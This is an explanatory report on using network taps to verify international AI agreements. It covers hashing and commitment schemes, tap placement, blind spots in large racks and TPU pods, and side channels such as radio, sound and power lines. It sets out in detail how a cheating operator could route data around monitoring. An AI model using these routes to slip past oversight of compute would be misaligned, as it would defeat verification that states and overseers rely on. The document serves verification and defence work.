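# Network taps for verifying international AI agreements: what they must do and what limits them in practice

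## What a network tap is and what an AI treaty would ask of it

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a communication link for monitoring. Taps are common equipment. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that financial regulators depend on them for complete, time-stamped records of trading, and that the German stock exchange has disclosed that it runs dozens. In the last few years, a small group of researchers has proposed putting taps on the cables of AI data centers, which could let one country check another's claims about how it uses its AI chips without seeing the models, the code or the customers' data.

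As in arms control, a state that worries about advanced AI may still refuse to limit its own work if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. When asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes him to show how contested one-sided restraint is. Inspectors with full access to a data center could settle many of these doubts, but it is hard to imagine a government letting a rival's inspectors read its most valuable models.

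The literature takes its names for the two parties, Prover and Verifier, from computer security. The Prover operates the monitored data center and must show that it complies with the agreement. The Verifier, usually a rival state or a treaty body, checks the Prover's claims. In a treaty between equals, each state would be both Prover and Verifier.

As far as published work shows, no agreement in force requires network taps. In April 2026, Cankaya and his co-authors described international agreements on AI as "potential". The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reported that existing national and regional rules concentrated on the institutional side of verification.

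### What travels on the cables

An AI data center can be treated here as a building full of AI chips, with a few optical fibers leading out and an enormous number of cables inside. Edge traffic, which engineers call north-south traffic, passes between the building and the outside world. It consists of users' requests, the models' answers, administrators' login sessions and diagnostic data. Internal traffic, or east-west traffic, passes between machines inside the building.

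Edge traffic is light because text takes little data to send, even with the formatting added to it. A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and the service often wraps each token in its own formatting. In an example of OpenAI's format reproduced in Cankaya's research note, delivering the word "Hello" takes 228 characters.

The compute fabric, the fast internal network that joins AI chips so that they can work on one task, carries the intermediate numbers of the computation. During training these include gradients, the corrections that the chips must share after each step to keep all copies of the model the same. A second internal network, the storage fabric, carries datasets, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

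Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compared the network loads of training and inference using Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 chips. In the simplest form of training, each group has to send and receive a full set of gradients, about 812 gigabytes, every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. If the same 128 chips were reading users' text instead, they would take in roughly 85 kilobytes of tokens a second. The training figure is about 1.5 million times larger, and much of the later argument about where to put taps relies on this difference.

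### How a tap copies traffic

A passive tap splits off part of the light in a fiber. The simplest kind is two glass fibers whose cores the manufacturer has fused, so that some of the light crosses into the second fiber and the rest continues to its destination, a little dimmer. It contains no logic and cannot change the traffic, but the receiver at the far end must still get enough light to work. Copper cables, which data centers use for short distances, carry electrical signals instead of light, so a tap on copper has to read and rebuild the signal electronically.

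An active tap receives the traffic and sends it on, so it can delay or rewrite what it forwards. A Prover could smuggle data past the monitoring by hiding it in the timing of messages or in little-used fields of their headers (the addressing information in front of the content). An active tap can remove this hidden data, which is the reason for using one. However, it adds delay, and if it fails, the link is cut. Cankaya's note therefore favors active taps at the edge, where a model already needs 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token and nobody will notice a slight additional delay, and passive taps inside, where the chips are constantly waiting for one another.

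In either case, a processor has to turn the copied traffic into a record. The usual candidate is an FPGA, a chip that is fast enough to keep up with the link and whose circuit the owner configures after manufacture.

### The procedure, from declaration to verdict

Proposals would give the Verifier hashes of the copied traffic, not the traffic itself. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data, from which nobody can compute the original data. The common SHA-256 function turns the letters "abc" into 64 characters that begin ba7816bf. It would also turn an entire encyclopedia into 64 characters, and moving one comma in the encyclopedia would produce a completely different string.

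A hash can serve as a commitment: its owner hands it over in advance and so cannot substitute other data later. Two people could play rock-paper-scissors by post this way. Each picks a move, adds a long random number, and mails the hash of the two together. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal their moves and numbers. A player who would now prefer paper to rock is stuck, because paper does not produce the hash already in the other's hands. (Without the random number, either player could hash all three possible moves and see which one fits.)

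In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Cankaya follows a single user's request through the whole scheme. The Prover has already declared what its chips are doing, and with which models, code and data. The request then enters the data center over a tapped link and the answer leaves the same way, both mixed with file transfers, login sessions and other customers' traffic. The tap hashes this stream in groups of packets, with no information about where any request begins or ends, and sends the hashes to the Verifier. The Prover receives an identical copy of this outgoing signal and recomputes every hash to make sure that the tap sends nothing else. It also keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest listing which stretch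 of hashes belongs to which file or request.

Later, perhaps much later, the Verifier picks a random subset of the hashes and challenges the Prover to produce the data behind them. The Prover must load that data into the verification cluster, an isolated set of machines that examines the data and releases only an agreed result. The cluster hashes the data again and compares the results with the original hashes. It reassembles the request and the answer, then replays the computation by running the declared model on the recorded request to check whether it produces the recorded answer. Finally, it checks the content against the treaty's rules. If every check succeeds, the Verifier may learn only which hashes passed.

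Some failures are more serious than others. If the data are missing or do not match their hash, the Prover has failed outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the declaration may have been false, but a technical fault could also explain it. Some machines in the cluster are controlled by the Prover and others by the Verifier. If they produce different results, the cluster releases no result and an investigation starts.

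Proposals differ on where to put the cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that the parties build and secure together. Cankaya's system overview puts the cluster inside the Prover's facility, so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The second arrangement seems easier for a Prover to accept, but it leaves the Verifier relying on machines in a rival's building.

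Edge taps are meant to stop the covert removal of a hidden computation's results through the tapped wires, according to Cankaya and colleagues, but they do not stop the computation from running. An undeclared model is of limited use to its owner if it can neither leave the building nor serve anyone outside it. The scheme relies on this and on guards who keep people from carrying the results out by hand.

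### The covert adversary

The proposals assume a covert adversary, a party that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Checking a random part of the record can deter such a party, but it would be a poor defense against an enemy who needs to succeed only once and does not care who finds out. For example, suppose a commuter considers skipping a $3 fare. If inspectors check one ride in twenty and the fine is $100, each free ride costs an average of $5 in fines, so a calculating commuter buys the ticket. Cankaya's overview takes this model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Under the model, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

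This turns the usual security problem around. The cheater has to stay hidden every time, while the Verifier has to find one instance. Suppose the taps have produced a million hashes and a thousand of them belong to forbidden work. A Verifier who challenges 3,000 at random has about a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the thousand. (That assumes that a challenge to a guilty hash really exposes it, which is a large assumption about replay.)

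The assumption about motives seems reasonable for a state that wants to stay in a treaty, since a state that doesn't can unplug the equipment, and the Verifier will notice. But the assumption is weaker if a government believes that a secret training run would bring a decisive strategic advantage, because a detection rate that deters minor cheating may not deter cheating for such a large gain. Another weakness is that attackers can practice in private on copies of the monitoring equipment and then use only the methods that worked.

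The most awkward weakness is that a mismatched hash does not show whether the cause was a covert violation or a malfunction, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Detection has few consequences for the Prover if it can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the treaty will not last long if the Verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes measuring the typical false alarms in testing and agreeing beforehand on a series of escalating disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice. He does not specify what that procedure would contain.

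### Which rules taps could serve

The overview lists rules that the United States, China and others might agree on. Developers would have to report AI systems during and after training. They could deploy only systems on an approved list, even for internal use. Some uses, such as covert influence campaigns and fraud, would be banned.

Taps can provide evidence on each of these, though the evidence differs somewhat. Undeclared training should leave traffic that no declared workload explains. Replay should expose an unapproved model, because the approved model that the Prover claims to have run will not reproduce the unapproved model's output. To find a banned use, the cluster has to examine what users asked and what the model answered. Cankaya considers banned uses the hardest to detect, because the model and the computation are both legitimate and only the purpose is not. He argues that a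 system that can catch them can also catch the other two. He also argues that coarse totals, such as the share of chips used for training, give a Verifier too little information about compliance with rules of this kind. A commenter in the online discussion of Cankaya's draft suggests checking inference (the running of finished models) first and relying on audits of trained models until the methods for checking training are ready.

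No tap can find a data center that the Verifier does not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks, and taps can help with two of them: confirming that declared work was what the Prover said it was, and confirming that the known data centers did no undeclared work. The third task, checking that a declared model has the properties the treaty demands, requires evaluations, which the verification cluster could run. The fourth is to make sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered stock of chips. For this, the paper proposes tracking chips from the factory to destruction, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

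This gap matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. A Prover who wants to cheat will pick the task where detection is least likely, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest part, as the same report observes. Perfect taps on every declared building would achieve little if the Prover could easily run an undeclared one.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, because rules on smaller projects would affect ordinary computers. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI in weapons as verifiable only to a limited degree, even after five years of serious effort. A tap can at best help show that a state has kept a rule, not whether the rule makes anyone safer.

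### From bandwidth limits to taps

Verifying AI rules through hardware was proposed slightly before network taps were suggested for the purpose. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that governments monitor the chips used for large training runs, partly so that countries could check one another. Scher and Thiergart then turned to the network. Their mechanism limits the bandwidth between groups of chips, without recording anything, enough to block training while still letting text through. This works because exchanging gradients takes far more bandwidth than sending tokens.

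Researchers have found ways to train across poorly connected sites by exchanging gradients about a hundred times less often and compressing them about a hundredfold. Allowing for both, Scher and Thiergart put the requirement for training at 13.1 megabytes a second, which reduces the gap from a factor of 1.5 million to roughly 150. Their illustrative limit of 1 megabit a second (125 kilobytes) each way is just above what the text needs and would slow such training about a hundredfold. Loading a full Llama model at that rate would take some 75 days, so the operators would need occasional periods of high bandwidth.

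The Verifier can check such a limit without reading any of the data, but the limit cannot distinguish one model from another, or a permitted use from a banned one. Scher and Thiergart point out that training may come to consist largely of models generating text for other models to learn from, and a limit that lets text through would hardly affect that work.

In July 2025 two reports proposed recording the traffic instead. Baker and colleagues made network taps one of six layers of verification, alongside security features in the chips, analog sensors such as power meters, and three methods that rely on people. Their taps would sit on internal links and log random samples of what chips or servers send each other. They noted that at 100 gigabytes a second, the approximate load between servers, a one-terabyte drive fills up in ten seconds, and that tapping every connection between individual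 chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the building.

In the same month, Harack and colleagues proposed networking hardware and enclosures that make commitments to all traffic, which a neutral data center would later check. They found the component technologies mature, but saw many unanswered questions about how difficult a large deployment would be, how much it would cost and how long it would take. The 2026 gateway paper cites them for the idea of "digital perimeters" around clusters.

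Designs from 2026 move the main tap from the high-traffic internal links to the edge, where there is far less to record and the traffic can be interpreted. Baker and colleagues had hoped for taps that both parties would vet. The newer designs largely give up on a device that both sides trust, and instead let each party watch what the other's device sends out.

### The requirement lists of 2026

Three documents from 2026 list what a tap would have to do. Cankaya is the sole or first author of all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent lists would be.

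The research note sets out the requirements most systematically. No traffic may bypass the taps, and they must capture it correctly, without omission, duplication or forgery. Their signed records must reach the Verifier intact. Their logic should be simple enough for experts to verify formally, or at least for experts to inspect the critical parts, and the signing keys inside them need protection. The gateway paper specifies one product, a "Secure Gateway Device" for the edge, and so concentrates on two secrecy requirements: the Prover must not be able to hide much information in the traffic, and the Verifier must not be able to extract the Prover's secrets. The MIRI overview covers the entire system, including the verification cluster.

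| | Cankaya, research note | Cankaya and colleagues, gateway paper | Cankaya, system overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links covered | Edge and internal, in full or by agreed sampling | All links between the data center and the outside world | Edge links of each monitored unit; other evidence optional |
| What the Verifier receives | Headers, hashes of contents, timestamps, signatures | Hashes | Hashes, without timestamps from the tap |
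| Basis of trust | Simple logic, protected keys, monitoring of the tap's output | Trust or monitoring by both parties | Redundant devices from separate supply chains, under physical guard |
| Performance | No significant harm to delay, bandwidth or reliability | As little added delay as possible; millions of packets a second | Automatic screening of millions of workloads a day |
| Scale | Manufacture and deployment at scale | Retrofit to sites of about 100,000 chips and beyond | Retrofit to existing chips through existing supply chains |
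| Cost ceiling | Below 5%, ideally below 1%, of monitored compute | No figure; existing and affordable technology where possible | Below 10%, ideally below 1%, of monitored hardware |
| Time to deploy | No figure | No figure | Weeks or months |

The documents disagree about timestamps, and the choice affects security. In the research note, the tap stamps and signs each record. Under the later overview, the tap may not send timestamps, because nobody can check the last digits of a very precise time, and a malicious device could use those digits to leak secrets to the Verifier. Instead, both parties note the time when the hashes arrive, which the gateway paper also allows. Headers raise the same concern about leaks, because even without content they show which machines exchange data. The research note would put headers in the log, while the other two documents would not send them.

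The 5% and 10% cost ceilings are closer than they look, because the 5% covers only taps and the 10% covers the whole retrofit. The research note cites an estimate that xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost about $9.3 billion. For a site like that, 1% is $93 million, 5% is $465 million and 10% is $930 million. None of these percentages is based on a calculation. The 10% is what Cankaya expects would be politically and commercially acceptable, and he adds that it would be sensible to pay far more if the alternative were a catastrophe.

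Only the overview demands deployment within weeks or months, a requirement meant to rule out designs that wait for new AI chips or unproven technology. That timeline would be optimistic as a forecast. Harack and colleagues thought that hardware outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, but they allowed a few years of serious effort before states could verify rules on data center computation at all. Baker and colleagues warned that a regime with small margins of error might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of devices. The edge designs avoid needing that many, provided that data can leave the building only through the edge.

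## Where taps must sit so that no traffic avoids them

The Verifier must tap every fiber that leaves a data center, because the Prover decides which fiber carries what. If the Verifier taps thirty-nine of forty fibers, the Prover can send all forbidden traffic over the fortieth. Random checks deter cheating because the Prover cannot predict which hashes the Verifier will challenge, but the Prover knows in advance which fiber is untapped.

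Cankaya's research note therefore first requires that all traffic into and out of the computing machines pass through at least one tap. In graph theory terms, the tapped links must form a cut, meaning that removing them all would leave no path between the chips and the outside world (for edge taps) or between the chips and storage or other chips (for internal taps). Once every link in the cut has a tap, the Verifier can safely examine only a random sample of the captured traffic.

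The boundary where the taps sit can run inside the building. In the gateway paper by Cankaya and colleagues, users' requests arrive encrypted, a machine inside the facility decrypts them, and the monitoring device sits just behind that machine, where the traffic is readable. This leaves the decrypting machine outside the boundary, which does no harm as long as no AI chips are outside it too.

The gateway paper counts a company's own other sites as part of the outside world, which matters when several sites train one model. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes software that lets Google train a model across more than one cluster, on over a million of its TPU AI chips. Harack and colleagues assume that training spread over many small data centers will lose little efficiency, and they conclude that small sites need monitoring too. If the Verifier draws the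 cut around each building, the edge taps must handle gradients as well as text. Cankaya's low estimates of edge traffic are for a site that only answers users, so they don't cover this case. If the cut runs around a whole campus, the exchange between buildings becomes internal traffic and the edge taps miss it.

### From the chip outward

Edge traffic must pass up through every level of the network on its way out, so taps at the top can capture all of it. Internal traffic goes only as high as it needs to reach its destination. A tap captures only traffic that reaches its level, so it misses any exchange that stays below.

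The lowest links connect a chip to its memory and to neighboring chips. Taps there would capture almost everything, including the kernels (the small programs the chip executes), but not the arithmetic inside the chip. Baker and colleagues consider such taps very difficult to build. Manufacturers put the memory in the same package as the chip, so there is no cable to tap. Nvidia's chips connect to one another over NVLink, a proprietary connection that outsiders cannot easily modify. Both kinds of link carry data at terabytes per second. A Verifier who captured all the kernels and data would still have to show that they came only from the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

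One level up, the links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second. Taps are considerably easier to add here because these links run through network cards, cables and switches that technicians can replace separately and that have more open specifications. But these taps miss traffic between chips in the same server (eight chips in the report's main example).

A rack used to be little more than a cabinet for servers, but in Nvidia's newer systems it works almost like one very large server. The Chinese company DeepSeek has served its models by spreading the stage that writes answers over 18 servers, with 144 chips in total, so taps on the server links would have captured the intermediate results that those chips exchanged. A rack with 72 closely connected chips would enclose half of that arrangement, and a rack with 144 would enclose all of it.

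Taps between scalable units, the level above the rack, capture the gradients of a training run that spans several units, but they miss the traffic of a job that fits within one unit's 256 chips. Two of the 128-chip groups that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would have fitted in one unit, so these taps would have captured only exchanges between groups in different units. Cankaya expects the lowest practical place for taps inside a unit to be between the leaf switches, which connect to the servers, and the spine switches, which connect the leaf switches to one another. Taps at the building's edge miss all traffic that stays inside the building.

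Baker and colleagues conclude from this that taps further out may be more useful as a supplement to re-running parts of the declared work than as an independent guarantee. Cankaya is more hopeful about the outermost taps, more because of what the traffic means than because of how much of it they capture.

### What each network can prove

Activations are the intermediate results that a model passes from one layer to the next. Cached attention data, or the KV cache, are intermediate results saved from text the model has already processed, so that it does not have to process the whole text again for every new token. Operators often move this cache from machines that process prompts to machines that generate answers.

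| Placement | Traffic captured | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Prompts, training commands, administrators' sessions, models' answers | Which tasks the operators set and which results left | Work that sends out nothing, or very little |
| Storage fabric | Datasets, model weights, checkpoints | Which models and datasets the chips loaded, and when they saved a checkpoint | Undeclared extra use of a model that is already loaded; anything that stays in the chips' memory |
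| Compute fabric | Gradients, activations, cached attention data | Whether the numbers that chips exchanged fit a declared job | Any job small enough to stay below the tapped level |

Edge traffic is the easiest to interpret because a prompt or a training script shows what the task is. Gradients and activations are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, but they are specific enough to one computation to identify it. According to Cankaya, a single slice of cached attention data can identify the processing of tens of thousands of tokens. If replaying the declared job doesn't produce the captured numbers, the chips were probably doing something else.

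Different violations therefore call for different taps. A secret training run across many scalable units has to exchange gradients over the compute fabric, where taps can capture them. If a run uses a single unit but an undeclared model, the storage taps should capture the weights when the chips load them. Neither set of taps would expose undeclared use of an approved model on chips that sit close together, because the weights are supposed to be there and the activations don't travel far enough to reach the compute fabric taps, so only the edge taps could detect it.

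### Would complete edge capture be enough?

In Cankaya's view, perfect capture at the edge of the cluster would make every other tap unnecessary. People outside can use the chips only by sending inputs and receiving outputs, and the taps record both if there is no other route in or out (the next section covers possible routes). Replaying the recorded inputs from the cluster's declared state then shows what the outputs should have been. Any output that the replay does not reproduce is evidence of undeclared work, and undeclared work that produces no output is of no use to anyone outside.

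The argument about inputs is the weaker half. Users can send any text or image, and the gateway design does not try to limit hidden messages on the way in. Files already in the cluster when the taps were installed will never cross them, so the argument also needs the cluster's declared starting state. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible way to check that state, by filling most of the cluster's memory with known data and asking for the data back. A cluster that can return it had little room for anything else at that moment.

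So whether edge taps suffice alone depends mostly on how much hidden information outputs can carry. Cankaya guesses that strict rules on formats and timing would leave about 100 bits a second for hidden messages leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips. He calls this rate the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps are enough, and nobody has measured it on a real data center. If the guess is right, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years, but a page of 2,000 characters would take less than three minutes, a 256-bit encryption key less than three seconds, and a yes-or-no answer a hundredth of a second.

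The edge-only argument is thus convincing for large results but fails for small ones. If a cluster spends three months comparing ten secret methods of training a model, and its owner only wants to know which was best, four bits are enough to identify it. The search for a flaw in a rival's software could have a similarly short result. At 16 to 32 bits per token, 100 bits a second is also enough to carry between 270,000 and 540,000 tokens of ordinary text a day, which is longer than most novels.

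Cankaya's threat model does not cover a computation whose value lies in one short answer. To extract 0.1% of everything the cluster can write, a cheater in that model would need 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second, at least 16,000 times the guessed capacity. That is reassuring if the worry is a service run secretly for many users, but it has no bearing on a computation that only needs to send out a short result. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the gateway paper, where they describe the remaining risk as covert internal computation combined with very low-bandwidth signals about its results. They say that defending against it requires other evidence, such as internal taps or accounting for chip time.

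A Prover could train a secret model, keep it in the building, and start using it openly on the day it quits the treaty. Until then, the edge taps might record nothing suspicious. If the treaty restricts who uses which models, the Verifier at least learns of the breach when the Prover withdraws, but a treaty meant to prevent such a model from existing will already have failed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with exactly that purpose, describes perimeter monitoring as a source of "some clues" and would rely on tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors for reasonable assurance. Its perimeter monitoring is cruder than edge taps because it measures power, heat and network bandwidth without recording any content. The objection still partly applies to edge taps, because they do not reveal a computation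 that sends nothing out.

### Racks and pods as blind spots

Internal taps could close this gap if forbidden work had to cross them, but the groups of chips that can work together without crossing a tap are getting larger. Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 chips by NVLink, through what Nvidia describes as copper spines. Simple optical splitters do not work on copper, so this traffic stays hidden unless Nvidia or another supplier helps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the connections inside the rack can carry 260 terabytes a second in total, while each chip has 1.6 terabits a second for traffic to other racks. For 72 chips, the outside links add up to 14.4 terabytes a second. The hidden capacity is 9 to 18 times larger, depending on whether the two figures count both directions in the same way.

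Cankaya worries most about a larger Nvidia system, the NVL576, which he says could pretrain what now counts as a frontier model within one rack. Nvidia has used that name for two different systems. In the 2025 plan, as reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, it was a single rack due in the second half of 2027. The 576 referred to pieces of silicon, four in each of the 144 processors that, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*, fit into the system. In March 2026 Nvidia gave the name to a system that The Decoder describes as eight racks of 72 processors each, with copper and direct optical connections. The single rack with 144 processors is still planned, under the name Kyber.

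This partly helps the Verifier, because some of the traffic between the eight racks would run over glass fiber, where a passive tap is conceivable. Tapping it may not be easy, since Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect the system to use co-packaged optics, which put the parts that turn electrical signals into light beside the chip instead of in a module that a technician can swap.

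None of this hardware is likely to be common soon. The research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because its central circuit board was hard to manufacture, according to The News' *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. The firm also expected the eight-rack system to arrive late or in small numbers. Tu (2026) reported the next day, in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, that Nvidia denied the delay.

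Google's pods are a larger blind spot, and they do not depend on Kyber. A pod is a group of TPUs with its own fast internal network, and outer taps capture only the traffic that leaves it. Cankaya warned that pods of more than 9,000 chips could complete a frontier training run without sending any traffic between pods. The pod that Gupta and Mugazambi described in April 2026 has 9,600 chips. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists the pod's speed as 121 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second) and its shared memory as two petabytes. The speed matches the chips' peak for 4-bit numbers, so the 8-bit speed should be about half.

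The table shows how much training could take place beneath the outer taps, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. For comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

| Hardware beneath the tap | Processors | Peak 8-bit speed | Time to repeat the Llama run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72, the rack generation before Rubin | 72 | 0.36 exaflops | about 8 years |
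| Single rack in Nvidia's 2025 plan | 144 | 5 exaflops | about 7 months |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 60 exaflops | about 18 days |

By this estimate, a single GB300 rack is poorly suited to training a large model in secret, though it could run or modify one. Cankaya's statement about the NVL576 seems too strong for the rack planned in 2025. That rack would have needed seven months to repeat a 2024 training run, and about six years for one ten times larger, unless training methods improve a great deal. The Google pod could finish the larger run in about six months.

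That run would still produce some traffic that a tap could capture. Gupta and Mugazambi describe two networks that leave each pod: Virgo, which joins TPUs for larger training runs, and Jupiter, which connects them to storage and other services. A run inside one pod could avoid Virgo, but its training data would normally arrive over Jupiter. Fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 60 terabytes, which a tap on Jupiter should capture during loading. But the data would fill only 3% of the pod's memory, so it might have to cross the tap only once. If models inside the pod generated the training text, that transfer could be very small.

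Checkpoints offer another chance to detect training. Operators save them to storage so that they don't have to start again after an interruption. According to figures cited in the gateway paper, Meta's training of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. But a pod with two petabytes of memory has enough space to hold checkpoints itself, so their absence from the storage fabric is weak evidence that no training took place.

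Some links within a pod are fiber, so tapping them would help. In Google's TPU 8i, a version of the chip for running finished models, copper cables join chips in groups of 32, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups. Tapping the fibers between groups would shrink the blind spot from about a thousand chips to 32. But Google's optical links leave little spare light for a splitter, so for now the whole pod may be a blind spot.

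### Merged networks, management ports and rerouting

The three placements are harder to tell apart in real buildings than in a diagram. Nvidia's scalable units give the compute fabric its own switches, but storage and ordinary Ethernet traffic share switches in some configurations. Google's Jupiter also carries both. When a cable is shared, the Verifier can't tell from the cable alone what kind of traffic it carries and has to rely on the addresses in the headers, which the Prover's machines write.

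When storage traffic and users' text share a link, a tap there also has to keep up with the storage traffic to be sure of catching the text. The storage ports of one scalable unit could in theory carry 25.6 terabits a second, while its users' text needs less than one gigabit a second. With separate networks, the Verifier could use a slower device to record all the prompts and answers.

Every management connection that can reach the outside world needs a tap or must be removed. Many servers have a small extra controller with its own network connection, which lets administrators restart the machine or replace its basic software even when the main system has failed. Cankaya's diagrams omit this management network for simplicity, so a plan that followed them literally would leave it without taps. The network carries little traffic, but a port that runs at one gigabit per second could carry ten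 million times the 100 bits per second that Cankaya hopes to leave for hidden messages.

Traffic can also change paths. Data center networks usually have several routes between two machines so that work can continue when a link fails, and the Prover's own routers choose among them. Taps that caught all traffic on the day of inspection can miss some later if someone changes a setting or connects a spare cable. Physically separating the networks helps because it leaves fewer routes to cover, and a cable's position is harder to fake than an address in a header. Cankaya considers replacing switches with versions that keep the networks apart, but expects add-on taps to be more practical at first because they disrupt less.

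Several taps along one path can reveal traffic that bypasses one of them. If a tap near a rack records a block of data on its way out of the building and the edge tap never records it, either the network lost the data or the data left by another route. Networks lose packets and send them again, so a few mismatches mean little, but a steady stream of missing blocks would need an explanation. For the comparison to work, both taps must group packets in the same way and hash only the contents, because an active tap at the edge rewrites the headers. The comparison cannot reveal a cable that avoids both taps, so someone still has to trace the cables.

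## Blocking physical routes around the taps

Tracing every network cable does not rule out other routes for data. A hidden transmitter can send data by radio or sound, power lines and cooling pipes can carry signals through the walls, and a technician can walk out with a flash drive. Taps record none of this. If one of these routes is open and fast enough, the Prover can keep secret work off the monitored fibers and still pass every check of the hashes.

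Cankaya's research note, last updated in April 2026, called the risk negligible as long as the facility had some rudimentary defenses. It put the fastest demonstrated radio leaks from isolated computers at about 1,000 bits a second over three meters. In May he published a longer survey, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), with figures hundreds to thousands of times higher. The survey includes a 2020 radio experiment that was 100 to 300 times faster than the note's figure. It also allows for equipment that the Prover has hidden in the building, while the note looked mainly at what ordinary computers emit. Cankaya still thinks the problem is solvable, but his solution is now a dedicated set of defenses around every group of racks.

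### The routes and their speeds

| Route | Rough capacity | Where the figure comes from | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100 to 300 kilobits a second | Experiment with ordinary memory chips | Metal enclosure, jamming, listening |
| Hidden fiber, or extra signals in a tapped fiber | Megabits a second or more | Estimate | Inspection, fresh light at the boundary |
| Sound in air | 100 to 800 kilobits a second | Experiments over 0.7 to 6 meters | Metal walls, jamming, listening |
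| Sound in solids | 2 to 17 megabits a second | Experiments through 5 to 6 centimeters of metal | Air gaps, vibration isolation |
| Sound in cooling water | Up to about 4 megabits a second | One experiment across a layer of water, not along a pipe | A break in the water column |
| Electrical signals in power lines | Several megabits a second | Household power-line modems | Filters, jamming |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits a second | Calculation that nobody has checked independently | Grounding |
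| A carried device | Terabytes per trip | Size of an ordinary drive | Guards and access control |

Only some of these routes work without hidden equipment. In the 2020 experiment, software alone made a computer's memory chips transmit by radio at 300 kilobits a second at very close range, and at 100 kilobits a second through 15 centimeters of concrete. Software can also send about 1 kilobit a second along a power line by varying how much electricity the processor draws. Reaching the faster speeds for sound and power lines requires purpose-built hardware, which an inspector might find. If time were short, MIRI would therefore block radio and power lines first.

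The laboratory data rates for sound also overstate what an attacker could achieve, since most were measured on clean, flat pieces of metal. In a test with ten centimeters of fluid between two steel plates, the rate fell to 19 kilobits a second.

Low-frequency magnetic signals can pass through metal walls, but they carry very little data. Demonstrations have reached between 5 and 100 bits a second. MIRI leaves this route open, along with heat.

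MIRI says the list covers every physically possible route, admits that this is a strong claim, and asks readers to challenge it. The claim matters because if a route were missing from the list, no defense would limit what it could carry.

### What noise does to a hidden signal

The Shannon-Hartley formula, a basic result of information theory, gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably:

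C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S and N are the signal and noise power at the receiver. If signal and noise are equally strong, a band 1 gigahertz wide can carry up to 1 gigabit a second. Coding techniques can approach this limit but not exceed it, so the Verifier does not have to guess which one the Prover will use.

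Suppose the Verifier wants to limit that band to 1 kilobit per second, which is a millionth of a bit per second for each hertz. Then log₂(1 + S/N) can be at most 0.000001, so S/N can be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 0.0000007. The signal must therefore arrive roughly 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. In decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, this ratio is about −62 dB.

For signals this weak, capacity is almost exactly proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. Cutting the leak to a tenth takes another 10 dB of shielding or jamming, and cutting it to a hundredth takes 20 dB. MIRI accepts a small leak because no finite amount of either would eliminate it.

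The Verifier can work on both parts of the fraction. Sensors and inspections limit how strongly the Prover dares to transmit, walls and filters weaken whatever it does transmit, and jamming raises the noise. MIRI multiplies the effects:

S/N ≤ (strongest unnoticed signal × share that gets through the walls) / jamming power

For example, if the walls let through one ten-thousandth of the signal (−40 dB), the jamming has to be about 160 times stronger than the original signal (another 22 dB).

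The effects of shielding and jamming multiply if the jamming reaches the receiver without crossing the same wall as the signal, as it would with two racks in one enclosure, a metal sheet between them and a jammer aimed at each. But MIRI's example puts the jammers inside the enclosure, so for a receiver outside, the walls weaken the jamming as much as the signal. The enclosure then helps only once it has reduced the jamming below the noise already present outside, and the two layers together provide less protection than the sum of their decibels.

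The formula also needs the strength of the strongest signal that would go unnoticed. This value cannot be derived from physics because it depends on the sensors and the inspectors, so someone would have to measure it in a real installation.

### How large a leak a treaty could tolerate

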